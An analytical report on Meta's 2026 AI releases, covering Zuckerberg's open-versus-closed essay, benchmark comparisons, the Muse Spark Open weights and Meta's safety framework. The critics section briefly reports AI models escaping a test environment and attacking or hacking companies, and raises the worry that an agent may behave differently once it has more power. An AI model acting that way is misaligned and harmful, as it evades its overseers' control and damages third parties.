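Zuckerberg argues that spreading capability is safer than concentrating it. On 10 August, Meta let anyone download a weak model but let people use a strong one only on Meta's terms. Even if he is right, his argument supports this approach only if access on Meta's terms counts as spreading capability.

His worst case is "leading AI labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". A closed model that anyone can use through an app or an API does not fit that description. Most of his examples require only access to a model. If both sides in a lawsuit can consult the same closed model, they are as evenly matched as if both had downloaded it. Much of what Meta promises is such access, including free versions for billions of people and an auction for extra computing. On this reading, Meta could keep every model closed without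 contradicting him.

But Zuckerberg also wants people to be able to check the power of institutions, including businesses. Access that a company can withdraw or alter is a poor check on that company. He made the same complaint about closed APIs in 2025. A downloaded model gives people power that Meta can't take back, but it has to be good enough to matter. Glimmer, though useful for private work on a laptop, would be little help to someone whose opponent had Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg himself calls even a two-month lead in AI "incredibly valuable".

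Zuckerberg writes that in some cases defenders will have "more advanced models as well". If defenders should stay ahead of the public, a developer has a reason to publish only its second-best model. Zuckerberg also accepts that the government may need a period of advantage with the most advanced systems.

Meta's closed models did not give defenders that advantage, however, because attackers could also sign up for Muse Spark 1.2. By withholding the weights, Meta kept the ability to monitor users and block dangerous ones. That may be a good reason to keep a model closed, but it means relying on a central authority to decide who may use the technology and for what, which Zuckerberg argues against.

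His argument therefore favours opening models close to the flagship, with a short delay at most. A reason to keep the flagship closed for good would have to come instead from the risk of misuse or from Meta's business. The promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 fits his argument much better than Glimmer does, but Meta could meet its commitment to "some open source models" and still fall well short of what he argues for.

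### The critics

Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* made the most detailed criticism. The column's author, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls the essay self-serving because its proposals match Meta's commercial interests. Faster data centre construction may help Meta build a cloud business, and chip controls hold back the Chinese companies that compete with its open models. Looser rules on training data would help Meta in court against the creators whose work it used. Protection for distillation would let it learn from the leading laboratories.

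The proposals do match Meta's interests, but this does not show that they are wrong. Zuckerberg's opposition to a ban on Chinese open models is a partial exception, because the ban would have removed Qwen, Glimmer's closest rival, from the American market. Self-interest could still explain his opposition, since Meta reportedly feared that a ban would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic.

Platformer's second, more serious objection is that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power over AI, when it is not clear that anyone can control the systems. OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which Zuckerberg cites as a success for open models. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports a similar objection from Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute. He noted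 that AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. He wants governments to arrange a pause.

Zuckerberg answers that people won't adopt agents they cannot trust. He reasons that if billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers will have solved alignment. This is the weakest step in the essay, because people can trust a product that works against them, and an agent that behaves well in daily use may behave differently when it has more power or a rare opportunity. He has a better reply to those who want only a few laboratories to have advanced AI. The attack on Hugging Face came from an unreleased model inside a closed laboratory, so keeping the weights secret did not prevent it.

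Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open source, which he considers important for defending voting and benefits systems against AI hackers. But he told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the systems were fully open. This overstates the case for Glimmer, because its licence lets competitors adapt and sell it without paying Meta, and users can move to Qwen or Gemma. Lane's worry is more convincing for the free personal agents that Zuckerberg describes, which would run on Meta's servers and know "everything you care about". The essay never mentions advertising, as PPC Land points out, although nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from it.

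TechRadar's *I read Mark Zuckerberg's 'The Future is for Everyone' AI manifesto* finds a contradiction between spreading AI to everyone and wanting America, its allies and sometimes Meta to lead. The two goals are compatible if the leader shares its best models and rivals stay close, so whether they conflict depends largely on what Meta releases. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) accepts the argument but calls Zuckerberg the last person to trust to deliver it. People waiting for Meta to open Muse Spark 1.2 still had to trust him to do so, but those who had downloaded Glimmer did not, because Meta could not take back their copies.

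## Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder: the models Meta kept closed

While developers waited for the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta launched three stronger models and kept them all closed. Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September 2026, followed by Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. Three days later, when Meta released its open version of 1.2, Wang said that the company would generally not open its most powerful models.

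### Muse Spark 1.3

Muse Spark 1.3 improved on version 1.2 mostly in coding and agentic tasks. Meta also tried to make it easier to use, drawing on months of experience with Muse Code and API customers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Meta offered the model through both services from launch but held back the max reasoning setting until it had finished more safety tests.

Wang called 1.3 Meta's biggest jump in performance so far. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that he thought it beat every Chinese model then available, wrote better code than GPT-5.6 Sol and could compete with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Meta's own scorecard compares 1.3 with version 1.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but not with Fable or any Chinese model, so it can't confirm those two claims. The consultancy IntuitionLabs likewise found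 that every comparison then available used GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.

Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of 1.3, though it still planned to publish those of 1.2. This was a step back from August, when Meta promised an open version of 1.2 just five days after launching it. Six weeks later, Meta still had not decided on 1.3. *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) describes the release of Muse Spark Open as Meta answering the question "with a different model instead". That is a fair description, but Meta had already promised developers a version of 1.2 in August, and releasing it did not rule out opening 1.3 later.

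### Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full

Meta built the two Wonder models on larger and stronger base models than that of Muse Spark 1.3, and trained them at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data centre in Ohio, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). A base model is the result of the main training run, before the developer trains it further to follow instructions and use tools. Meta called the project Watermelon internally. In early September, Zuckerberg described it as "a significantly more advanced pre-train" but would not commit to it reaching the frontier, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*.

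Both models accept text, images, video and audio, and can take in about a million tokens at once. Meta built them for agents and calls two of their abilities Active Memory and Active Focus. Active Memory is the ability to carry details about a user from one conversation to the next and retrieve them when they matter. Active Focus is the ability to keep working on a long task, which includes trying another approach when one fails and checking with the user before an important step.

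Muse Wonder costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens on Meta's API, according to ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026). A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens therefore costs $8.00, compared with $2.10 on Muse Spark 1.3. Wonder's price is close to that of a flagship model: in July, when Meta entered the market with lower prices than its competitors, the same job cost $10 on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and $11 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

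API customers can't buy Muse Wonder Full. Meta offers it only to Muse Code subscribers, who pay $50 or $200 a month, according to Le Fil IA's *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026), an automated French summary of the launch coverage.

Muse Wonder will also power parts of Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on 8 September, and subscribers will get the model first. Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Wang told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). At launch, it includes up to 100 million tokens a week, which would cost $125 at the standard input price of Muse Spark 1.3.

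Meta plans to use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone who uses Muse, including people who don't subscribe. This will probably involve distillation, as it did with Glimmer. If so, Wonder is valuable to Meta as a teacher model as well as a product, and a rival with Wonder's weights could also use it to train other models.

### Who measured Muse Wonder

Press reports disagree about whether Meta published any scores for Wonder. On launch day, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's claim to match ChatGPT and Claude came "without published benchmarks". Constantin repeated the point on 15 October, and Kitson wrote on 21 October that Meta had provided no performance data.

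They were mistaken. Meta's research post presents both models' results beside those of competitors and links to a fuller evaluation report. Constantin's launch-day article links instead to the shorter newsroom announcement, *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (Meta, 2026), which may explain the error.

Muse Wonder Full has the best score in six of the 14 rows in Meta's table, which compares five models, according to Le Fil IA. On the programming test DeepSWE 1.1, it scored 79.0, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 74.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 74.1. The ordinary Muse Wonder had the best score of the five on MemoryBench, with 85.6, but scored only 50.0 on ProgramBench, compared with 70.5 for Opus 5.5. Meta's record with Llama 4 is a reason for caution about its own tests, though its decision to publish the ProgramBench result suggests that it wasn't only trying to flatter its model.

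An outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, gave Muse Wonder Full 56 on its Intelligence Index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, three points above GPT-6 Astra and two below Opus 5.5, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026). The index has evidently changed again since August, when Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57, so these scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

Lambert similarly ranks the Wonder models behind only Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and about level with GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His ranking is based on published scores, so it adds little independent evidence, but the index result is enough to support Meta's claim to have reached the frontier. In April, Muse Spark was five points behind the leaders. However, the score of 56 is for Wonder Full, and developers who pay for Muse Wonder through the API get the other model.

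Meta argues that scores like these understate what a larger model can do. It ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted each model's scores on the kinds of task Meta had targeted late in training against its scores on untargeted tasks. Both models did better on the untargeted tasks when they reasoned for longer. But at a given score on the targeted tasks, Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones than the trend for 1.3 would predict. Meta attributes the difference to Wonder Full's larger base model.

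Meta chose both sets of tasks and was promoting the product, so this is suggestive at best. If the effect is real, the gap between Wonder and the Spark models is wider than their benchmark scores imply, and so is the gap between the models Meta sells and the one it gave away.

Wonder was Meta's first model close to the top of the industry since Llama 3.1 405B, but this time Meta did not release the weights.

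### Wang's rule

"We will generally not open-source our most powerful models," Wang said on 15 October, citing "both safety and capabilities". Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026), a Chinese business news report, includes a fuller statement in which he says Meta thinks it very important to keep opening good models over time and intends to do so.

Meta had not said this so plainly before, though unnamed sources had suggested as much to Axios in April. Under Wang's rule, Meta keeps a top model closed unless it finds a reason to make an exception.

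"Generally" allows for exceptions, but Wang did not say what would justify one. An exception would mean publishing a model that the rule would otherwise keep closed. Meta could keep a weaker model closed without breaking the rule, because the rule covers only what Meta will not publish.

"Most powerful" is harder to interpret. The table lists the closed models in order of launch, with the prices Meta charges for them.

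| Model | Closed launch (2026) | Standard API price, input / output | Weights published by 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Private preview only | No |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | $1.25 / $4.25 | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | $1.25 / $4.25 | Yes, as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | $1.25 / $4.25 | No |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | $4.00 / $20.00 | No |
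| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Muse Code subscribers only | No |

Wang may have meant the strongest models Meta has at any given time. A model would then be covered only until a better one replaced it, so Muse Spark 1.3 probably stopped being covered on 12 October. Wonder would stop being covered when its successor arrives, which may be soon, because Zuckerberg said in September that Prometheus was already training the models after it. Or Wang may have meant any model above some level of capability. Such a model would stay closed even after Meta had replaced it several times, at least until Meta raised the level.

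Muse Spark 1.2 fits the first interpretation well. It was Meta's flagship when Meta promised to open it, and by the time Meta released the weights, it was offering three stronger models. But this would also fit a fixed ceiling just above 1.2. Muse Spark 1.3 is a better test because it is no longer Meta's strongest model. If Meta publishes its weights, the rule is a delay. If Meta keeps it closed and later opens only models about as strong as 1.2, there is probably a ceiling.

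Meta does not open a model just because a newer one has replaced it. The original Muse Spark and version 1.1 are both weaker than 1.2, and Meta has opened neither. Few developers would want them now that they can download 1.2, so this is weak evidence of Meta's attitude. But it does show that developers can't use Wang's rule to predict which model Meta will open next. They have only the second half of his statement to go on, and "good" is an easy standard to meet. Another model like Muse Glimmer, which is good for its size, would satisfy the intention Wang expressed.

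### What "capabilities" means as a reason

Safety is an understandable reason for keeping a model closed, whether or not the evidence supports it in this case. "Capabilities" is a puzzling one. Since Wang said "both", he presumably didn't just mean that a more capable model is more dangerous, because that is also a safety reason.

He could have meant size. Zuckerberg had given investors that reason in 2025, and Wonder's base model is larger than those of the Spark models. But size doesn't explain why Meta would withhold the weights from hosting companies, which could run the model for everyone else.

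The more likely meaning is that a frontier model is worth too much to give away. Meta can charge almost four times as much for the example job on Wonder as on Muse Spark 1.3, and it can use Wonder to train its other models. Constantin reports that Meta's shares rose by as much as 4.7 per cent on news of the launch. In 2024 Zuckerberg said he would publish models only as long as it helped Meta, and that condition leads to Wang's rule once Meta has a frontier model to sell.

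Meta's choice of which model to open is consistent with this. Lambert judges Muse Spark Open to be weaker than the Chinese open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so open weights of that quality were already available. Wang said in September that Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of every Chinese model. If he was right, opening it would have given people a better model than any they could already download.

The safety explanation predicts the same choice, because a release adds more danger when people can't already download something as capable. So we can't tell from the pattern which of Wang's two reasons mattered more.

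It does show that Meta was willing to give up a chance to lead in open models to keep 1.3 closed. According to Constantin, Wang also said on 15 October that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that those models should be American. By his own ranking, Meta could have taken the lead from the Chinese developers by publishing 1.3, but it published a weaker model that left them ahead. Perhaps Meta needed more time to prepare 1.3 for release. If not, protecting its better models mattered more to Meta than having American open models win.

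### Zuckerberg's "quite dangerous" remark

Five weeks before Wang stated the rule, Zuckerberg criticised rivals for holding models back. He told Alex Heath, who runs the technology newsletter and podcast Sources, that some laboratories are "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous". Constantin calls this "close to the opposite" of Wang's rule.

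The two statements conflict only if "releasing" means publishing weights, and it probably doesn't. Zuckerberg named no company, but Heath's next question mentioned Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell access to closed models. A complaint about unpublished weights would have applied to the flagship models they already sell, but Zuckerberg was talking about "more advanced" models that they were "not even" releasing. That sounds like models nobody outside the companies can use. He criticized the same practice in his August essay.

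Zuckerberg also made clear that he was not promising open weights. "It's not that everything we do is open source either," he told Heath. According to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, he doubted that billions of people would ever buy a Mac Studio, a powerful Apple desktop computer, and set it up at home to run an agent. He wanted to give them an agent that runs in Meta's cloud. Meta's actions in October were consistent with that aim, since it put Muse Wonder on sale the day it announced it.

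His complaint is still difficult to apply, even as a complaint about access. Heath recorded the interview on 4 September, two days after Meta held back the max reasoning setting of Muse Spark 1.3 for safety tests. Meta also had Watermelon, which it did not release for another five weeks. Any developer that tests its models before launch will have a stronger one that the public can't use. Zuckerberg can't have objected to that, so he must have meant withholding a model for a long time or for good, but he didn't say how long is too long. Without a limit, it is hard to distinguish a rival's dangerous caution from Meta's own.

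Anyone can subscribe to Wonder Full for $50 a month, but that is expensive for most of the billions of people Zuckerberg wants to reach. They will get the free version of Muse, and Meta has promised Wonder to subscribers first. Zuckerberg argues that people are safest when everyone has comparable AI, which applies to the difference between paying and free users as much as to the difference between open and closed weights.

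Zuckerberg also said in the interview that he had helped recruit Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the private messaging service Signal, to build a confidential virtual machine for Muse. This would be a computer in Meta's cloud whose contents "even Meta cannot see". The Next Web pointed out that nobody outside the company could check this until Meta published the details. Privacy is one of the main benefits of open models, which people can run at home. If the virtual machine works, using Meta's closed models would be almost as private, though Meta could still change or withdraw them.

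## Muse Spark Open: what Meta released and how far it trails

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, previously Meta's largest open model. Meta published Muse Spark Open's weights three days after launching Muse Wonder. The first open Muse model, Muse Glimmer, was small enough to run on a laptop and far weaker than anything Meta sold. Muse Spark Open is much closer to Meta's paid models because it is a near copy of Meta's flagship in August.

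### What Meta published

Meta designed the model for coding and agents. It accepts text, images, audio and video, and can take in up to a million tokens at once, which Artificial Analysis equates to about 1,500 A4 pages. Meta trained it to browse the web, operate desktop computers and phones, and hand parts of a large job to other agents that it starts and coordinates, according to *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta engineers wrote that post for the website of PyTorch, the machine-learning software that Meta created.

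Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those without the hardware can pay a hosting company. Meta lists seven that offered the model from the first day: Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI. Constantin notes that Meta has committed up to $27 billion to Nebius, a Dutch company.

These companies now sell nearly the same model that Meta had been charging for since August. Such competition is the main commercial risk of publishing weights, but Meta was risking little by October. It was already selling the better Muse Spark 1.3 at the same price, so few customers would have kept paying Meta for version 1.2. The licence also requires larger hosting companies to make a separate agreement with Meta.

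Meta released some software with the weights, including kernels, the small programs that carry out individual steps of a model's arithmetic on a chip. PyTorch reports that the new kernels ran between 1.03 and 3.95 times as fast as custom kernels on Nvidia's GB300 chips. The whole model's gain is much smaller, at 3 per cent on AMD's MI350. Developers can also train the model further with TorchTitan, a PyTorch tool that supports learning from examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.

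Neither announcement lists the training data, Meta's original training code or the base model among what Meta released. Outsiders can therefore adapt Muse Spark Open but can't rebuild it or check what it learned from. The base model would have helped developers who wanted to do all the later training themselves, without first undoing habits that Meta had trained in. But Meta also built Muse Spark 1.3 on it, so publishing the base model would have given rivals the starting point for a model that Meta was keeping closed.

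### Who can run it

Memory is the main obstacle to running Muse Spark Open. All 816 billion weights have to stay in memory because each token may use a different 42 billion of them. At the usual two bytes per weight, they take up 1,632 GB. *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026) gives the download size as about 1.5 TB, which is the same amount in binary units. Rounding each weight to one byte halves the requirement to 816 GB and usually reduces accuracy only slightly.

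Apple's Mac Studio, a desktop computer, comes with up to 512 GB of memory that its graphics processor can use, so two have up to 1,024 GB. That is enough for the one-byte version, with 208 GB left for the operating system and the model's working record of the text it is processing, but not for the two-byte version. Meta announced that the model runs on two Mac Studios but didn't give the precision. Meta must have used a compressed version, because 1,024 GB divided among 816 billion weights is only about 10 bits per weight.

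The model is fast enough to be useful on such machines because it is a mixture of experts. For each token, the chip has to read only the active weights from memory, which take up 42 GB at one byte per weight. The M5 Ultra chip in the newest Mac Studio reads 1.2 TB per second, so it could generate at most about 29 tokens per second. If it had to read all the weights, the limit would be about 1.5 tokens per second. Apple reports more than 36 tokens per second from four linked Macs, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026).

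Meta tested the two-Mac setup on real work. The model fixed bugs and added features in Ice Cubes, an app for the social network Mastodon, and went through video footage frame by frame to find and crop the best shots. Zuckerberg credited a collaboration with Apple and its new chief executive, John Ternus. In 2024 he had cited Apple's control over the iPhone as a reason for Meta to want an open AI platform.

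Meta calls Muse Spark Open the first model in its class to run on a desktop, though that depends on how one defines the class. Aleinikov (2026) calculates in *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* that the Chinese model GLM 5.3, stored at one byte per parameter, fits on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Such a server has 1,128 GB of memory, so a slightly more compressed copy of GLM 5.3 should fit on two Mac Studios too. Kimi K3 would not fit, because its 2.8 trillion parameters would need 1,400 GB even at half a byte each.

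Muse Spark Open also fits on one eight-chip H200 server at one byte per weight. Compressing it to half a byte per weight should reduce it to 408 GB, but Aleinikov puts the requirement for Nvidia's 4-bit format at 700 GB or more. Some parts of the model probably stay at a higher precision, and long inputs need additional memory.

A hospital or a law firm could therefore keep its records in the building and run a model of this quality on two desktop machines, if only a few people use it at once. An organisation with hundreds of users would need servers. People with a laptop can't run it, and Owen recommends Glimmer to them instead.

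### A safety-trained version of Muse Spark 1.2

Meta released the model without a version number, six weeks after Muse Spark 1.3. According to Lambert, many observers thought because of the timing that safety training might have "broken" the model. He thought it was much more likely to be Muse Spark 1.2 with added safety training. Wang had said in August that Meta was preparing to open 1.2, and the new model scored only one point below 1.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

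Lambert was right. PyTorch's post names Muse Spark 1.2 in its title and says the open version builds on the August release, with extra safety training for use outside Meta's own systems. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) also gives 1.2 as the starting point.

Muse Spark Open shares a base model with 1.3, which may have added to the confusion but fits this account. The shared base implies that versions 1.2 and 1.3 came from the same main training run and that Meta improved 1.3 through later training. So by keeping 1.3 closed, Meta was protecting several weeks of additional work on coding and agents rather than a larger model. That work drew on what Meta had learned from Muse Code and its API customers. Developers can now attempt similar training on Muse Spark Open, but they don't have Meta's customers to learn from.

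The safety training seems to have done little damage overall, since the score on a broad index fell by only one point. On DeepSWE, which tests longer programming work, Meta reports 60 for Muse Spark Open, compared with the 59.3 it reported for version 1.2 in August. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the score fell from 82.9 to 76.4, almost back to version 1.1's 76.2. That test has 89 tasks, so the fall amounts to about six of them. The extra training may have made the model refuse or mishandle some tasks. Meta may also have tested the two models with different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools.

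The release fulfilled Meta's promise of 10 August. It took 66 days, which is slow for a promise of weights "in the next few weeks", in the words of Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The release did not settle whether Meta would open Muse Spark 1.3.

### The distance from Meta's closed models

Meta released the weights 71 days after the closed launch of Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August. Llama 3.1 405B had no such lag. The delay was still short for a model that Meta was selling, but 1.2 was Meta's flagship for only the first 28 of those days. When the weights came out, 1.3 was 43 days old and Muse Wonder had already overtaken it.

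The Intelligence Index gives a better idea of how much ability Meta held back, but its scores are hard to compare over time because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests. According to the changelog in its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, it changed the index twice in the first week of September. Those changes are why Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 in August but only about 40 in October. Artificial Analysis (2026) then introduced version 5 on 27 October.

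Version 5 gives equal weight to four areas:

- Knowledge work covers office tasks, business software and long professional documents.
- Coding includes FrontierCode 2.0, in which a model changes real open-source software and passes only if the people who maintain it would accept the change.
- Science includes research tasks at the command line and hard physics problems.
- The general section consists of difficult academic questions and a test of factual knowledge that also counts how often a model makes up an answer.

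Muse Spark Open scored 39 on version 4.3 of the index, which was in use when the model came out. On version 5, no model with published weights scored more than 32 at the end of October, so Muse Spark Open can't have scored higher. The table compares it with each closed Muse model on a version of the index that covers both.

| Closed model | Its score | Muse Spark Open | Gap in points | Index version |
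|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 40 | 39 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 39 | 17 | 4.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36 | 32 at most | At least 4 | 5 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | 32 at most | At least 4 | 5 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | 32 at most | At least 12 | 5 |

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)* gives Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 36. This is almost certainly a version 5 score, because a 36 on version 4.3 would place the model below the one it replaced.

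Muse Spark Open therefore scores close to the model it came from, moderately below 1.3, and far below the Wonder models. The seventeen-point gap is more than three times the gap between the original Muse Spark and the leaders in April.

The most surprising entry in the table is Muse Ember, a cheap model that Meta released in November for simple, high-volume work. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Developers can get it only through Meta's API and Muse Code, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Within four weeks of releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta had a budget model that scored at least four points higher on the index. Ember won't be better for every purpose, because it is weak on factual knowledge, where it declines to answer 64 per cent of questions.

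### Its place among open models

Meta described Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model to date, and it was by a wide margin. Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at about the same time, and Artificial Analysis (2026) briefly listed it as the leading American open model, with a score of 26. Muse Spark Open scored 13 points higher. On JobBench, which tests agents on work tasks, Meta reports 61.8 for its own model and 31.1 for Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab.

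Several Chinese models ranked above Muse Spark Open. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro leads with 46 in the ranking published by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* ("Just released: America's strongest open-source model! Would it rank only seventh in China?", 2026). GLM 5.3 scored 45, and Ling-3.1-flash, which Ant Group had just released as an open model, scored 41. Muse Spark Open was level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Lambert similarly places it above the older GLM 5.2 and below GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

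Meta's own results also show Muse Spark Open trailing in coding. Terminal-Bench gives a model a command line and a job to finish, such as building or repairing software, and checks the outcome. Riley reports that Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on version 2.1 of the test, behind Kimi K3 (85), GLM 5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The real gap may be wider, because Meta ran the competitors in its own harness, and a model usually does best in the harness its developer trained it to use. Aleinikov points out that the developers of GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 report higher scores for their models than Meta does.

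The order reverses on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model can choose the right tools. It gives the model requests in plain language and access to 220 tools on 36 live servers. The requests don't name the tools, so the model has to work out which ones to call and in what order. Muse Spark Open scored 89.2, ahead of every rival that Meta listed, including the Chinese ones. This fits Meta's emphasis on agents, but Meta measured the score itself, so the same doubt about harnesses applies.

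The model's other advantage is cost. The table gives Aleinikov's figures, most of which he took from Artificial Analysis. The last row lists the hardware he considers necessary.

| | Muse Spark Open | GLM 5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | 39 | 45 | 44 |
| Cost per index task | $0.84 | $2.01 | $2.00 |
| Output tokens per second | 102 | 67 | 43 |
| Hardware | At least 700 GB at 4 bits | One server with eight H200 chips, at 8 bits | More than one server with eight B200 chips |

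Hosts charge almost the same per token for Muse Spark Open as for GLM 5.3, but Muse Spark Open generates about half as many tokens per task. For work it can do reliably, a customer would therefore pay less than half as much and wait less. The six-point gap on the index matters mainly for harder jobs, where a failed task has to be redone even if the first attempt cost little.

Open models appear much further behind the best closed models on version 5. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led both versions with 58, but GLM 5.3 fell from 45 to 32, doubling its gap with the leader from 13 points to 26. Artificial Analysis found open models weakest on the academic questions and on scientific research at the command line, both among the tests it added or rewrote. It also moved most of the index to tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. The fall could mean that open models had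 learned too much from public tests, or that they are worse at science. Either way, the October score of 39 probably made Muse Spark Open look closer to the frontier than it was.

### "Weaker", or back in the race

Press and specialist reactions differed more in emphasis than in fact. In an article with a headline about Meta opening a "weaker AI model", Constantin presents the release as part of a policy of keeping the best models closed. Lambert's subtitle was "US open weights are back!"

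Constantin compares Muse Spark Open with what Meta could have released, while Lambert compares it with what American developers could previously download. The index supports both views. On the version in use that week, the model scored 17 points below Meta's best model and 13 above its nearest American rival with published weights.

Lambert estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models shrank by about half. He writes that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. In his view, American open models had been nearly irrelevant to anyone who needed top performance, and now they were behind but relevant. Measured in index points, the gap shrank by more than half, with the distance to MiMo-V2.6-Pro falling from 20 points to 7. But he also observes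 that the new American models were competing with Chinese ones that had been out for months. Meta released Muse Spark Open 91 days after Kimi K3 came out, and it scored five points lower.

Constantin's comparison is more useful for judging Meta's policy because it shows what Meta chose to withhold, whereas Meta's lead over other American developers depends partly on how little those developers had released. Lambert's comparison is more useful for a developer who had to choose a model in October, since the alternatives with published weights mattered more to that choice than Meta's closed models.

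### Reasons to expect wide use, and signs of it

Lambert expected the model to do well for two reasons. In his analysis, Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first. Demand was also growing quickly. Hosting companies were expanding, and many businesses wanted a model they could train further and control. He thinks open models became good enough for open-ended agents with GLM 5.2, and Muse Spark Open was above that level.

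The first reason only partly applies. GLM 5.3 can run on the same kind of server as Muse Spark Open and scores six points higher, so Meta's model trails it on performance for its size. Buyers who avoid Chinese models will still prefer Meta's, and its lower cost per task may win over others. Lambert sees the custom licence as the main obstacle, although he thinks many developers will ignore it.

He was writing two days after the release, so this was a forecast. Early signs show that the model has attracted interest and is readily available. Aleinikov wrote that within a day it had become the most discussed AI release of the week. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed copies of open models, posted a version on the day of the release. The instructions on its page, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, start with a 4-bit copy for people with less memory. The page had seven likes at that point,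 but it was too early to judge demand from that count.

Download figures would understate the use of a model this large, because a hosting company may download the weights once and then serve thousands of customers. The number of tokens that hosts process is a better measure.

Muse Spark Open soon lost its advantages. On 23 October, eight days after its release, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis (2026) expected to lead all open-weight models once Moonshot published the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on version 5 of the index, at least 14 points more than Muse Spark Open. By December, Amazon's Ergo had overtaken Muse Spark Open as the best American open model.

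Muse Spark Open also competes with Meta's own Muse Ember. Customers who chose Muse Spark Open for its low price can now get a higher-scoring model from Meta for $0.10 per million input tokens. Ember won't work for customers who need to keep their data on their own machines or retrain the model, so they are the most likely to stay with Muse Spark Open.

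## Safety as a reason for opening one model and closing another

In spring 2026, Wang said the original Muse Spark was "not suitable for open sourcing", citing safety checks. In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a stronger model from the same family, after giving it extra safety training. On the day of the release, Wang gave safety as one of two reasons for generally keeping Meta's most powerful models closed. Meta could have applied a single standard to all of these decisions, depending on how it measures danger and what had changed by October.

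### How Meta rates a model

Meta sets out its standard in the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version came out in April 2026, when Muse Spark launched. It covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, change or shut down an AI system. For each area, Meta describes threat scenarios, or ways a model could help cause a catastrophe. In one, a small group with little skill learns to carry out complex biological work.

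Meta first tests a model without its safeguards and gives it one of three ratings. The table shows what each rating means under the April version and how the consequences have changed since the first version, published in February 2025.

| Rating | What it means | Consequence in 2025 | Consequence since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |
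| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to one | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Developing the model further could substantially contribute to one, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

Meta can therefore release a high-risk model if it adds safeguards and shows that they reduce the risk to the moderate level. The new version is looser in that respect but stricter about which models count as high risk. In 2025 the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the model was essential to it. Now a model only has to be a material factor.

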